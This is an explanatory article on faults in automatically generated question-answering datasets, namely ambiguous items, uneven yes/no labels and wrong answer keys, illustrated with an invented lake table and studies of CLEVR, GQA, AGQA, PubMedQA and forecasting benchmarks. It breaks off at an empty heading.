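# Ambiguous answers and uneven yes/no labels in automatically generated question-answering datasets

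## Generated questions, their answer keys and two common faults

A question-answering dataset is a collection of questions with recorded answers. Researchers use these datasets to train and test language models and other systems, and a dataset used for testing is called a benchmark. People can write the questions by hand, or a program can generate both questions and answers from existing data, such as a table of facts or a photograph with labeled objects. A generated test can be almost any size, and perhaps nobody has read its entire answer key.

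Two faults are common in tests of this kind. Some questions have more than one defensible answer although the key accepts only one, and some sets of yes/no questions have mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. Both faults are easy to produce by accident, even with a very small table.

### Five lakes

Suppose a program has this invented table to work from.

| Lake | Country | Area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
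| Ambra | Arland | 900 |
| Birk | Arland | 400 |
| Corrin | Belmark | 650 |
| Dale | Belmark | 120 |
| Esk | Corvia | 80 |

The program also needs a question template, a sentence pattern with slots to fill from the source data, such as "In which country is Lake [name]?" For each row of the table, the program puts the name into the slot and records that row's country as the answer, so five rows give five questions. The gold answer is the one that the dataset records as correct and uses for scoring. An item is a question together with its gold answer and any context, such as an image or a passage.

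The program can compute a gold answer as well as copy one from a cell. For "Which is the largest lake in Arland?" it keeps the rows for Arland, sorts them by area and returns the top name, Ambra. It also computes yes/no answers. Given the template "Is Lake [name] larger than [number] square kilometres?", the name Dale and the number 100, it compares Dale's area, 120, with 100 and records "yes". One run produces both the question and its answer, so a thousand tables take little more labour than one.

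### What takes the place of the table

Real generators differ in their source data, and also in whether a program computes the gold answer or a language model writes it.

When questions are generated from tables, a language model often writes the wording and a program computes the answer. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, had GPT-5.5 draft templates for questions about football transfers, reviewed the drafts by hand, and then used a deterministic program to compute each answer and fetch the rows that support it. They filled each of 214 templates once from the real database and once from a copy with altered facts, which gave 428 questions. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes the reverse order, in which a language model writes a database query, the query runs, and the model then writes a question that the result answers.

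A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of two entities and the relation between them. The first row above would become (Lake Ambra, lies in, Arland). *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) turns every triple in a graph of scholarly publications into two template questions, one in each direction, such as "What papers did this author write?" and "Who wrote this paper?"

An annotated image can also be treated as a table, with a row for each object. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) uses rendered scenes of three to ten simple solids, so the shape, size, colour, material and position of every object are known. Each question template comes with a small program. For "How many red things are there?", the program takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applies the same idea to photographs with labelled objects, attributes and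 relations, and contains 22 million questions.

Running text has no table cells to copy answers from, so a language model commonly writes the answer key as well as the questions. Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, cut British public health guidance into sections and had the model Llama-3.3-70B write two multiple-choice questions for each section, each with one correct option and six wrong ones. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, used no source text. They gave language models only a structured outline of a subject and had them write whole test suites, including the reference answers.

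A gold answer written by a language model can be wrong for any reason that the model can be wrong. An answer computed from data is safer, but it inherits any errors in that data. *CHIRP* (2025) reports wrong gold answers in 9 of 100 questions sampled from Hudson and Manning's set, where a program computed the answers from the annotations. Computing the answers also does not prevent ambiguity.

### An ambiguous item and a skewed set

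Reversing the first template gives "Which lake is in [country]?" Corvia has one answer, Esk, but the program finds two rows for Arland, one for Ambra and one for Birk. If the program's author told it to return the first row, the gold answer is Ambra, and a system that answers "Birk" is marked wrong even though Birk is also in Arland. This is an ambiguous item, meaning that more than one answer is defensible but the key accepts only one. It occurs even though the table is correct and the program runs as written.

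Writing one item per row does not help, because the question about Arland would then appear twice, once with the gold answer Ambra and once with Birk, and a system that gives the same reply both times cannot get both right. *SynthCorp* (2026), a platform that generates tests for data-analysis agents, checks that no two copies of a question have different answers. It also adds constraints to questions that allow several readings, much as adding "largest" leaves only one answer for Arland. Yes/no questions can be ambiguous too. "Is Lake Birk large?" has no clear answer when the lake covers 400 square kilometres.

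The second fault is label skew, a marked majority of one gold answer. Filling the template about area with the number 100 gives four questions with the answer "yes", because Ambra, Birk, Corrin and Dale are larger than that, and one with the answer "no", because Esk is smaller. The set is therefore 80% "yes". Another template can skew the set towards "no". "Is Lake [name] in [country]?", asked of every lake with every country, gives 15 questions, of which 5 have the answer "yes" and 10 the answer "no". If the program instead fills both slots from the same row, every answer is "yes". Each of these items is clear and has a correct key, so reading them one at a time will not reveal the skew.

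### Wrong keys and hard questions

An ambiguous item is easy to confuse with one whose gold answer is wrong. If a typist had entered Lake Esk's area as 80 instead of 800, "Which is larger, Lake Dale or Lake Esk?" would still have exactly one right answer, Esk, but the key would list Dale. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found both faults when they audited 16 question sets built on knowledge graphs in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*. The question "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" had the gold answer 2005, which is wrong on any reading. Another question, about an American actress, had Lindsay Lohan as its only accepted answer. She fits the question, but it was worded so loosely that Barbra Streisand and Angelina Jolie do too.

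Whether an answer is wrong depends on what the question is about. In Wang and Liu's altered database, the gold answer follows the table, so a system that gives the real-world fact instead is wrong.

A wrong answer key and a faulty question need different repairs. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They kept an item and corrected its key if only the key was wrong, but removed items with faulty questions because many such questions have no simple fix. One of these asks whether a baby in a photograph has socks on, when there is no way to tell from the photograph. They made both repairs because they wanted a test on which a score of 100% is attainable.

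A question can be hard without having either fault. Answering "What is the total area of the lakes in the country that has the second-largest lake?" takes several steps: identifying Corrin as the second-largest lake, locating it in Belmark, and finding that Belmark's lakes total 770 square kilometres. Many systems might make a mistake along the way, but the question has only one defensible answer, and the answer key contains it.

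A table of scores doesn't distinguish between these cases, because systems lose the mark in each. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 vision-language models on 23,250 items and found 695 that no model got right. They checked these manually and found that 27.8% were defective. Some had wrong gold answers and some were ambiguous. Others had a separate problem, in which the scoring rule failed to recognise a right answer in different words or a different format.

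The mixture can be much worse for image labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examines photographs that 66 image classifiers all got wrong. Of the 1,833 with a settled relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% in the whole collection. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could name an object that was present and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what someone collecting hard images wants. The two studies use different material, so their percentages are not comparable, but in both, universal failure is poor evidence that an item is hard.

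Zheng and colleagues therefore flag ambiguity and wrong gold answers separately from difficulty. They kept 14,893 of the 16,669 generated items. Models that wrote more unusable items also tended to write items that were less effective at separating strong systems from weak ones, with a correlation of about −0.62. This is the expected direction, but the result is only suggestive because it covers just six models.

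### What each fault does to a score

Let p be the share of yes-items in a set, and suppose p is above one half. A system that always answers "yes" is right on every yes-item and wrong on every no-item, so its accuracy is p. This is the constant-answer baseline, the score of a system that always gives the most common answer. In the questions about 100 square kilometres, p is 0.8, so a system can score 80% without knowing anything about lakes.

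Baselines this high occur in practice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a baseline accuracy of 89.4% for a set of judgments on a model's responses to medical questions. The baseline's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of item, is still 50%.

Skew also narrows the gap between the scores of better and worse systems. A system that can reliably answer the same share s of yes-items and no-items, and says "yes" to the rest, has an expected accuracy of s + (1 − s)p, where p is the share of yes-items. If s is one half, it scores 90% on the skewed set, only 10 points above a system that always says "yes". On an even set, the two would score 75% and 50%.

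Ambiguity does its damage at the top of the scale. Let a share a of the items have k equally good answers each, of which the key accepts one. A perfect answerer gets all the clear items, a share of 1 − a. On each ambiguous item it knows all k answers but not which of them the key holds, and if it picks at random it is right one time in k. Its expected score is

(1 − a) + a/k = 1 − a(1 − 1/k).

With a = 0.1 and k = 2, the ceiling is 0.9 + 0.05, or 95%. As k grows, it falls towards 1 − a, here 90%. A perfect answerer loses the whole mark when the gold answer is wrong, so one wrong key lowers the score as much as two ambiguous items with two answers each.

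Harris and colleagues worked out such a ceiling for their health questions. They first ran an ambiguity filter, which is a rule, person or language model that marks items as clear or ambiguous so that the ambiguous ones can be removed. Their filter was a language model that looked for invalid questions in general. Experts then read a random sample of 800 items from the finished set, from which the team estimated that 5.5% of the set was still ambiguous or otherwise invalid. The residual ambiguity, or share of items still ambiguous after filtering, is therefore at most 5.5%. In most of the bad items, one supposedly wrong option was as good as the gold answer, so k is usually 2 and the formula gives a ceiling of 1 − 0.055 × 0.5, or about 97%.

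The tested models averaged about 60% on the invalid items, somewhat above the 50% expected by chance, and GPT-4.1 reached 78.6%. The ceiling is therefore an expected value, not a hard limit. A system that happens to share the generator's tendencies, such as naming the first lake on a list, can score above it, while a system with the opposite tendencies can score as low as 1 − a with no less knowledge.

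When a dataset has both faults, the gap between its baseline and its ceiling narrows from both ends. A yes/no set with p = 0.8 and a tenth of its items ambiguous has a baseline of 80% and a ceiling of 95%, which leaves 15 points between complete ignorance and complete knowledge.

### Overall and conditional balance

A question set has overall balance when it contains equal numbers of yes and no answers. It has conditional balance when those numbers are equal within each group of questions that share wording or subject.

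A dataset's answers can be balanced overall without being balanced within each type of question. For example, the five questions about 100 square kilometres could be joined by five that ask whether each lake is larger than 800, which is true only of Ambra. The ten answers would then be five "yes" and five "no". A blind model, which receives the question text without the image, video or passage it asks about (here, the table), could still get eight of the ten right by answering "yes" whenever the question mentions 100 and "no" whenever it mentions 800. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, made this argument about questions on photographs, where "yes" was correct for 87% of those that began "Do you see a".

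One way to get closer to balanced labels is to write mirrored pairs, two questions worded so that exactly one has the answer "yes", such as "Is Lake Ambra larger than Lake Birk?" and "Is Lake Birk larger than Lake Ambra?" The labels can still be uneven when the questions are grouped by the lake they name first. If Ambra is the largest lake in the dataset and Esk is the smallest, the answer is always "yes" when Ambra comes first and always "no" when Esk does. A claim of conditional balance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the questions were grouped.

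Another remedy is downsampling, which deletes items with the more common answer until the set has the desired proportions. Downsampling the five questions about 100 square kilometres to an even split leaves two. But an even split is not always the right target. The base rate is the share of "yes" answers in the population of questions that a set represents. If four in five of the lakes people ask about are larger than 100 square kilometres, then 80% "yes" accurately reflects those questions, even though a system can score 80% on them without knowing the size of any lake.

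## Where several true answers and one-sided labels come from

The question "Which lake is in Arland?" fails because a country can have more than one lake, and the single row used to generate the question doesn't show that there is a second answer.

Real data has the same problem. In the knowledge-graph datasets that Zhang and colleagues audited, one question is about which heraldic supporters the British coat of arms includes. The gold answer is "lion", which omits the unicorn. For another question, "What was the book written by Charles Darwin?", the answer key lists too many answers, with 153 entries, of which 94 are distinct. The wording implies a single book, but a system that names one is right only if the scoring rule accepts any match, and mostly wrong if the rule requires the full list.

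### Shared names

Several entities can share a name. The question "What does George Wilson do for a living?", from the same audit, could be about a character in *The Great Gatsby*, another in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace*, or any of several athletes. A knowledge graph gives each of them a separate identifier, but a question that includes only the name is ambiguous.

Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved*, calculated how much ambiguity limited scores on SimpleQuestions, a set of 108,442 questions about the public knowledge graph Freebase. The question writers saw only one fact for each question, so they could hardly know which other Freebase entries had the same name as the entity in that fact. To be marked correct, a system had to return that entity and the fact's relation.

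One of the questions is "who wrote gulliver's travels?" Freebase has four entities with that name: the book, a television miniseries, an American film and a French film. In the set, "who wrote ...?" refers to the author of a written work in 132 questions, the writer of a film in 67, and the source of a film's story in 9. The gold answer is the story relation for the miniseries, which nobody could work out from the question.

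Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer automated the search for such cases. For each question, they looked up every entity with the same name, collected every relation paired with the same sentence pattern elsewhere in the dataset, and kept the combinations that exist in Freebase. More than one combination remained for 3,675 of 10,845 questions (33.9%), which means these questions had several valid readings. A system can still guess the more common reading, which puts the ceiling at 85.2%. This implies that the guess is right on about 56% of the ambiguous questions. Another 1.8% of questions do not mention their subject, which lowers the ceiling to 83.4%.

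This ceiling left less room for improvement than published results had suggested. Scores had risen from 61.6% in 2015 to 77.0% in 2017, apparently leaving 23 points to gain. One team had reported 86.8%, which is above the ceiling, but two other groups could not reproduce it. Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer built a system from standard parts that scored 78.1%, or 91.5% when they accepted any valid reading. Among 50 of its remaining errors, they found 14 more questions with equally good readings that their exact matching had missed, so the true ceiling was probably lower. The ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. Two readings count as different here even if both lead to the same answer, so ambiguity would lower the ceiling less on a dataset that scored only the final answer.

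### Dates, loose categories and missing facts

Some questions ask about facts that change. WebQSP, a widely used set of questions from Google's search suggestions with answers from Freebase, includes "Who is the president of Peru now?" The gold answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. That answer is outdated, but the question isn't ambiguous, because it has one right answer on any given day. A question about a changing fact is ambiguous when it doesn't specify a time. For example, "What city's population is 6,690,432?", from a set called KQA Pro, has the gold answer Dalian, but another city may have had that population in a different year.

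Category words can be vague. One question in the audit asks how many theatre plays are "in mystery", and the gold answer is 1. Perhaps the graph contains one play with that tag, but a reader who counts every play with a murder and a detective will get a different number. "Who is Greece's leader now?" has the gold answer Karolos Papoulias, who was president until 2015. Zhang and colleagues class this answer as outdated, but the question was also ambiguous from the start, because Greece has both a president and a prime minister, and "leader" could mean either.

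A true fact that the source leaves out is harder to detect. "What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene?" has the gold answer *Darwinius masillae*, although many other fossils qualify, including *Moeritherium lyonsi*. A program can guard against multiple answers by counting the matching facts before it writes a question, but it can count only the facts in the source. In the lake table, "Which lake is in Corvia?" seems unambiguous because Corvia has one row. If the table omits Corvia's smaller lakes, the question is ambiguous, and no check against the table will reveal it.

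### How often the faults occur

Zhang and colleagues read more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from their 16 sets. They took 300 from ComplexWebQuestions, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from most of the others. Two annotators judged each pair independently and settled disagreements by discussion. On average, 57% of the pairs were correct, with rates ranging from 20% for MetaQA, a set about films, to 98.7% for FreeBaseQA, a set of trivia questions. With only 60 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the order of the individual sets is uncertain. Sampling error cannot explain such a low average, however.

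Faults can also pass from one dataset to another. ComplexWebQuestions was generated by extending the database queries behind WebQSP. In the audit, 52% of the WebQSP pairs and 49.3% of the ComplexWebQuestions pairs were correct.

Only some of the other 43% of pairs are ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues describe gold answers that are incorrect, outdated or incomplete, and questions that are ambiguous, too simple or impossible to answer. They give examples of each type but no separate counts. Some examples are factual errors, like the year recorded as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Items that are ambiguous in the sense used here fall under two of the types. Zhang and colleagues list the coat of arms under incomplete answers and Darwin's books under ambiguous questions, although both faults come from a relation with many true values.

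A smaller check does separate ambiguity from error. For *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected 16,000 yes/no questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. Three of the authors then relabelled 110 of the questions, and their answer differed from the recorded one in 11 cases. Six of these were ambiguous or debatable, and in the other five the original annotator had misunderstood the passage. Eleven cases are not many, but ambiguity was about as common as error even though the annotators had already thrown out questions they found unclear.

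Zhang and colleagues also built a replacement for the datasets they criticised. Their generator, KGQAGen, starts from a topic on Wikipedia's list of vital articles and takes about 15 facts around it from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that is still maintained. GPT-4.1 checks whether the facts support a question that needs at least two steps of reasoning. If they do not, the model lists entities to explore, and the program adds 10 to 15 facts around each. Once there are enough facts, the model writes a question, its answers and a database query that should return those answers.

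The program then runs the query on Wikidata. The model wrote the question from a small sample of facts, so the query can return a second answer that was not in the sample. If the results differ from the model's answers, a smaller model has up to three attempts to repair the query, and the program discards the item if they all fail. This left 10,787 of 15,451 items. One weakness is that the repair step changes only the query, so a repaired query could match the recorded answer by adding a condition that the question does not mention.

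Zhang and colleagues found 289 of 300 randomly sampled finished items correct, or 96.3%. Some of the large gap between this figure and 57% has little to do with the method. They judged their own dataset, and it was too new for its answers to be out of date, while many of the older datasets rely on a copy of Freebase from 2016 or earlier. The query also cannot detect facts missing from Wikidata, and the same limitation applies to any dataset that a program checks only against its own source.

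### Why true statements are easier to produce

Labels skew toward "yes" because tables, knowledge graphs and articles mostly record what is true. The lake table, for example, has a row that places Esk in Corvia but no rows for the countries Esk is not in. A program can turn a recorded fact directly into a question whose answer is "yes". To get a "no", it has to make up a false statement that is plausible enough to ask about.

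A statement missing from the source may still be true. If a knowledge graph leaves *Moeritherium lyonsi* out of its Eocene fossils, a program that treats every missing fact as false will generate a question about whether the animal dates from the Eocene and wrongly record the answer as "no". The same missing fact can also make another question ambiguous.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) includes 211,300 questions generated from the titles of medical research articles, and 92.8% of them have the answer "yes". Each title used is a statement with a present-tense verb. A program turns it into a question by putting a word such as "is" or "do" at the front, adjusting the grammar and adding a question mark. For example, a title stating that certain electrocardiogram changes predict ventricular fibrillation becomes a question asking whether they do.

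The program chooses the answer by checking whether the verb in the title is negated, not by using the article's findings. If there is no negation, it records "yes". One title states that liver grafts from selected older donors "do not have" significantly more of a certain kind of injury, so the program drops the "not", asks whether the grafts have more injury, and records "no". Only about 15,200 of the titles (7.2%) have such a negation, presumably because researchers would rather announce an effect than the lack of one.

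Jin and colleagues also selected 1,000 articles whose titles were already questions, such as whether taking statins before bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation. Two medical students labelled them, one with access to the article's conclusion and one without, and discussed their disagreements. The answers were 55.2% "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe".

Both groups of questions come from the same collection of articles, but they differ for reasons besides human labelling. An author who phrases a title as a question may well have a less settled result to report, so the two groups probably contain different kinds of study. The rule for statements also cannot produce a "maybe". Jin and colleagues knew that the generated labels were noisy and uneven, and used those questions only for training. They tested systems on questions from the labelled group, where always giving the most common answer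 scores 55.2%.

### Skew in questions that people ask

Questions written by people can also have skewed labels. Clark and colleagues collected real Google searches, such as "Are there blue whales in the Atlantic Ocean?" The people who typed them did not know the answers and were not writing a test, but 62.31% of the questions in the training portion have the answer "yes". When one author sorted a sample of 200 questions by topic, "yes" was the more common answer in every topic, from 54.5% for sports to 87.5% for fictional events, although only eight questions were about fictional events.

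The share of "yes" answers is higher in two other datasets. Clark and colleagues put it at 80% both in QuAC, where people ask about a Wikipedia article they cannot see, and among the yes/no questions they extracted from MS MARCO, a dataset with free-form answers.

The paper does not explain the lean toward "yes", but one plausible reason is that people who ask whether something exists or happened often have some reason to suspect that it does or did. The collection method may add to the lean, because annotators kept a question only if they could find a passage that answered it, and the passages rarely contain negations. To answer "no", an annotator usually had to find a statement that ruled the thing out, such as one that a series was filmed in Toronto when the question was whether it was filmed in the White House. Annotators probably discarded some questions whose true answer is "no" because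 they found no passage that settled them.

### Random combinations and failed predictions

A program that combines entities at random produces the opposite skew, with mostly "no" answers, as pairing every lake with every country did. With 200 countries instead of three, only one pair in 200 would be true.

Questions about the future also often have more "no" than "yes" answers, because a specific event can fail to happen by a given date in many ways. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had them search the web and write questions about the last months of 2025. Other agents checked the 14,073 resulting questions for quality and clarity, and 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. In January 2026, agents looked up what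 had happened. The answer was "yes" for 436 questions (29.1%) and "no" for 1,058 (70.6%), and the other five had no valid outcome. The lookup makes some errors, but far too few to explain the difference.

Bosse and colleagues noticed that agents would read about a plan announced by a large institution and ask whether it would go through within three months. The answer was almost always "no", because such institutions work slowly. Precise wording probably contributes as well. A deadline or numerical threshold makes a question easier to settle, but also adds a condition that the event can fail to meet.

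People who write forecasting questions produce a similar skew. Bosse and colleagues put the share of "yes" answers at about 30% for Metaculus, a platform where people write and forecast the questions. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) uses 500 questions from Metaculus and three other platforms, and only 15% of the answers are "yes".

Which answer is more common still depends on the question template. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) breaks down a sample from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes some questions from forecasting platforms and generates others from fixed templates. About 12% of the platform questions had the answer "yes". The share of "yes" answers varied widely among some of the templates.

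| What the template asks | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Will a country have more conflict events of a given type than its recent average? | 5 of 20 |
| Will it have more than ten times as many? | 0 of 20 |
| Will a vaccine for a given disease exist? | 0 of 20 |
| Will a chess player's rating be at least 1% higher? | 0 of 10 |
| Will a chess player's ranking be as high or higher? | 4 of 5 |
| Will a swimmer still hold a world record? | 5 of 5 |

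These questions covered no more than about the next three months, and vaccines and swimming records seldom change that quickly. A template about whether they will change therefore produces "no" answers, and one about whether they will stay the same produces "yes" answers. Asking whether someone else will have broken the swimmer's record would change all five of the last answers to "no" without making the question any harder.

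### Questions written backwards from the news

Bosse and colleagues' agents read news and asked about events that had not yet happened. Other builders start from a report of something that has already happened and write a question that someone might have asked beforehand. This favours "yes", because news is mostly about things that happened. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example that school closures in Nevada make the news but schools staying open in Washington do not. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which includes 2,621 questions written from news articles, also warns that the answer to most such questions would be "yes", so a language model changed key entities in the questions to offset this.

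The selection affects both the answers and what the questions are about. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters soon stop writing about it, so a generator that works from later articles is unlikely to ask about its third-quarter revenue. Paleka and colleagues point out that this was a reasonable question to ask in 2024, and that the answer was zero.

Paleka and colleagues' main example is Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions generated from each day's news, introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024). One question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this without having read the report. A forecaster who went by how often such things happen would answer "no", but the gold answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the benchmark's questions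 are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they admit this judgement is subjective.

To account for the skew, Dai and colleagues told the model to write one "yes" question and one "no" question for each article, so the benchmark's labels cannot show how uneven they would otherwise have been. The "no" questions are still based on things that happened. One asks whether the key prosecution witness in a New York trial will be "someone other than" Michael Cohen. The witness was Cohen, and the model produced a "no" question by reversing what the article reported.

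## Generating questions that have only one true answer

A program can prevent many ambiguous questions by counting the possible answers before it writes a question. For the template "Which lake is in [country]?", it would look up the country's rows and write the question only if there is exactly one. Corvia passes this check but Arland and Belmark do not, so removing the ambiguity also removes two of the three questions.

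### A question as a small program

In CLEVR, a dataset of questions about rendered scenes, the program behind each question includes this check. Suppose a scene has four objects, from left to right: a green cube, a red sphere, a yellow cube and a blue cylinder. The program for "What colour is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has six steps.

1. Keep the spheres in the scene, which leaves the red one.
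2. Check that exactly one object is left.
3. Find everything to the right of it: the yellow cube and the blue cylinder.
4. Keep the cubes, which leaves the yellow one.
5. Check that exactly one object is left.
6. Return its colour, yellow.

Steps 2 and 5 use a function called "unique". If it receives a single object, it passes the object on. Otherwise it raises an error and flags the question as what Johnson and colleagues call "ill-posed". This question would be ill-posed if the scene had a second sphere, or a second cube to the right of the sphere.

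"What colour is the cylinder to the right of the sphere?" passes both checks in a scene with only one cylinder, but a system can answer it without finding the sphere. Johnson and colleagues call such a question degenerate. It has only one true answer, but it doesn't test the spatial reasoning it seems to test. For the question to be neither ambiguous nor degenerate, the scene must contain at least two cylinders, with exactly one of them to the right of the sphere.

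The uniqueness rule is stricter than it needs to be. If two yellow cubes stood to the right of the sphere, "yellow" would still be the only right answer, but the program would reject the question because the description must match a single object. The rules also allow some questions that are easier than they look. If both cubes in a scene are brown, a system can pick the wrong one and still get the colour right.

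Sampat, Kumar and colleagues (2021) added a third rule in *CLEVR_HYP* for questions about imagined changes to a scene, such as painting a small green ball cyan. They keep a question only if the change alters its answer, so that a system cannot succeed by ignoring the change. But for yes/no questions, this makes the correct answer always the opposite of the answer for the unchanged picture, so a system could ignore the change and reverse that answer.

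### Abandoning bad slot values early

A simple way to apply these rules is to fill every slot at random, run the program and discard the question if it fails. Consider the template "What colour is the [shape] to the [left or right] of the [shape]?" in the four-object scene. With three shapes and two directions, there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 ways to fill it. Only two, the cube to the left of the sphere and the cube to the right of it, are neither ill-posed nor degenerate, so random filling would take nine attempts on average to find a usable question.

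Johnson and colleagues instead use a depth-first search, which fills one slot at a time and checks the unfinished question against the scene. If the search starts with the last slot and tries "cube", it finds two cubes, so "the cube" cannot serve as a landmark. It abandons all six ways of completing that question at once. If it tries "cylinder" and then "right", it finds nothing to the right of the cylinder and abandons three more.

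The saving is much greater for long questions. The largest CLEVR templates have 19 slots, enough to describe four objects by size, colour, material and shape and to link them with three spatial relations. If any attribute can be left blank, each object has 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 possible descriptions, and each link has four possible directions. That gives 324⁴ × 4³, or about 700 billion, ways to fill the template, and most of them fail in any given scene.

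CLEVR's first author posted a version of the generator code on GitHub as jcjohnson. For a slot that must identify one object, this code lists only the descriptions that fit exactly one object in the scene, rather than trying all 324. It is less strict about degenerate questions, and allows up to about a tenth of the relations it considers at a step to be unnecessary. The code contains no explanation for this, but a strict rule would reveal something about the scene. If relations were always necessary, a blind model could infer from "the cube to the right of the sphere" that there are at least two cubes.

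Johnson and colleagues could also arrange the scenes to suit the questions. They left small horizontal and vertical gaps between the centres of objects in the image, so that it would less often be unclear which object was further left. They defined "behind" by the camera's direction along the ground. These measures require a complete record of the scene and control over its layout, which are not available with photographs.

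### Photographs with incomplete annotations

Hudson and Manning generated the GQA questions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that people annotated by hand. The annotators could not mark everything. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and annotators record each one independently with probability r. The chance that they record exactly one is 2r(1 − r), which is 18% if r is 0.9. In those cases, "What is the dog doing?" passes a uniqueness check even though the photograph shows two dogs.

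To reduce this risk, Hudson and Manning ran object detectors, which find and name objects in an image, with a threshold low enough to include low-confidence detections. If the detectors find only one bear, for example, the generator can use a direct reference, such as "the bear" or "this animal". Otherwise it uses an indirect reference that adds a detail, such as "the white bear" or "the animal behind the tree".

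A false detection does little harm here, because it only makes the description of the bear longer than necessary. A missed object is more serious. Because the detectors were trained on Visual Genome's annotations, they may miss the same kinds of object that the annotators missed. Indirect references have a similar weakness. Annotators gave each object only about one to three attributes, so a second white bear may be in the data with no colour recorded.

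Some questions may have several true answers even when the annotations list only one. Hudson and Manning avoid asking about relations that tend to have several instances, such as what is on the table. Because this rule depends on the type of relation and not on a count, it still works when annotators have missed most of the objects. However, it also excludes the question when there is only one thing on the table. The generator can still ask about some of these cases by narrowing the category, as in "What kind of fruit is on the table?"

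Questions with the answer "no" need a false detail, which Hudson and Manning call a decoy. For a photograph of a red apple, the program might ask "Is the apple green?" A decoy has to be plausible, but if it is too close to the truth, people will disagree about whether it is false. For each concept, Hudson and Manning therefore listed the alternatives that are too similar to use, so the program does not use orange as a decoy for something pink. As a result, the questions cannot test whether a system can tell such colours apart.

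These rules limit GQA to a narrower range of questions than people ask. Its 1,878 possible answers cover 70.6% of the answers in VQA, a dataset of questions people wrote about photographs. GQA also has no "why" questions and none that require reading text in the image.

### Repairs to a set of video questions

Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala (2021), in *AGQA*, applied a similar method to 9,600 short home videos. Their 28 templates produced 192 million questions. The program checks that each question has one answer in the annotations, so it does not generate "What were they holding?" if the person held several things. It compares two actions' lengths only if the lengths differ by more than seven seconds, because annotators often disagree about when an action starts and ends.

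Annotators labelled objects in only five frames per action, so they might miss someone briefly touching a table. The program would then assign the answer "no" to the question "Did they touch a table?"

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled some of these gaps with rules. For example, if a person is carrying something, the program adds that they are also holding and touching it. They could not write a similar rule for watching a phone, because people often, but not always, touch a phone while watching it. Another rule assumes that someone holding a dish picked it up just before, which is wrong when the person walks into view already holding it.

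The dataset leaves out questions where rules could not fill the gaps. It has no questions about spatial relations in the 30% of videos with the sparsest spatial annotations. It also leaves out questions about how many times someone did something, because some annotators had marked each bite of food as a separate action and others had marked the whole meal as one.

They then had workers check a sample of questions in two ways. When the workers judged whether the recorded answer was correct, they accepted it for 83.5% of open questions. When they chose an answer from a list instead, their choice matched the recorded one only 57.9% of the time. Choosing is harder than confirming, and agreement also fell on questions with two possible answers, from 86.7% to 73.9%. But the drop was about twice as large for open questions, as one would expect if some of them have several good answers. A worker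 who confirms that someone held a blanket may not notice that the person also held a pillow.

A year later, *AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) presented a revised dataset and listed the changes. Most of the wording changes address faults that counting answers could not detect.

| Question or phrase | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "touching" or "contacting" a television | The person watches the television without touching it | Ask whether they are "interacting with" it |
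| Interacting with a doorway | It is unclear what counts | Drop these questions |
| "the thing they were doing to" an object | It is often unclear what this refers to | Drop the phrase |
| "the object they held before running" | It is confusing in a question that mentions another time | Drop the phrase |
| "What did they hold first, a blanket or a chair?" | The person held a dish before either of them | Ask only if the answer came first overall |

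Another repair addresses two templates that can produce the same question with opposite answers. Suppose a person picks up a blanket 5 seconds into a 30-second video, starts looking out of a window at 12 seconds, and holds the blanket until the end. The program generates the question "Did they hold a blanket before looking out of the window?"

One template treats holding as a relationship between a person and an object, which the annotations record frame by frame. The person is holding the blanket in some frames before 12 seconds, so the program answers "yes". The other template treats "holding a blanket" as an action that starts at 5 seconds and ends at 30. Under this template, an action happens before another only if it has finished by the time the other begins. The person is still holding the blanket at 12 seconds, so the program answers "no".

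Both versions would pass a uniqueness check, because each program finds exactly one answer. But "before" can mean either that the holding had started or that it had ended. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose the frame-by-frame reading, which is probably how most people would understand the question, and removed the template that asked whether an action occurred.

That template had produced 66.5 million of the original 192 million questions. The loss matters less in practice because researchers test models on a balanced version with only 3.9 million questions, of which all six templates for simple yes/no checks together supplied about 0.59 million. But removing the template presumably also removed clear questions, such as whether someone sneezed. Rewording could also have kept the other reading of the blanket question, as in "Had they put the blanket down before they looked out of the window?"

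### Minimum differences

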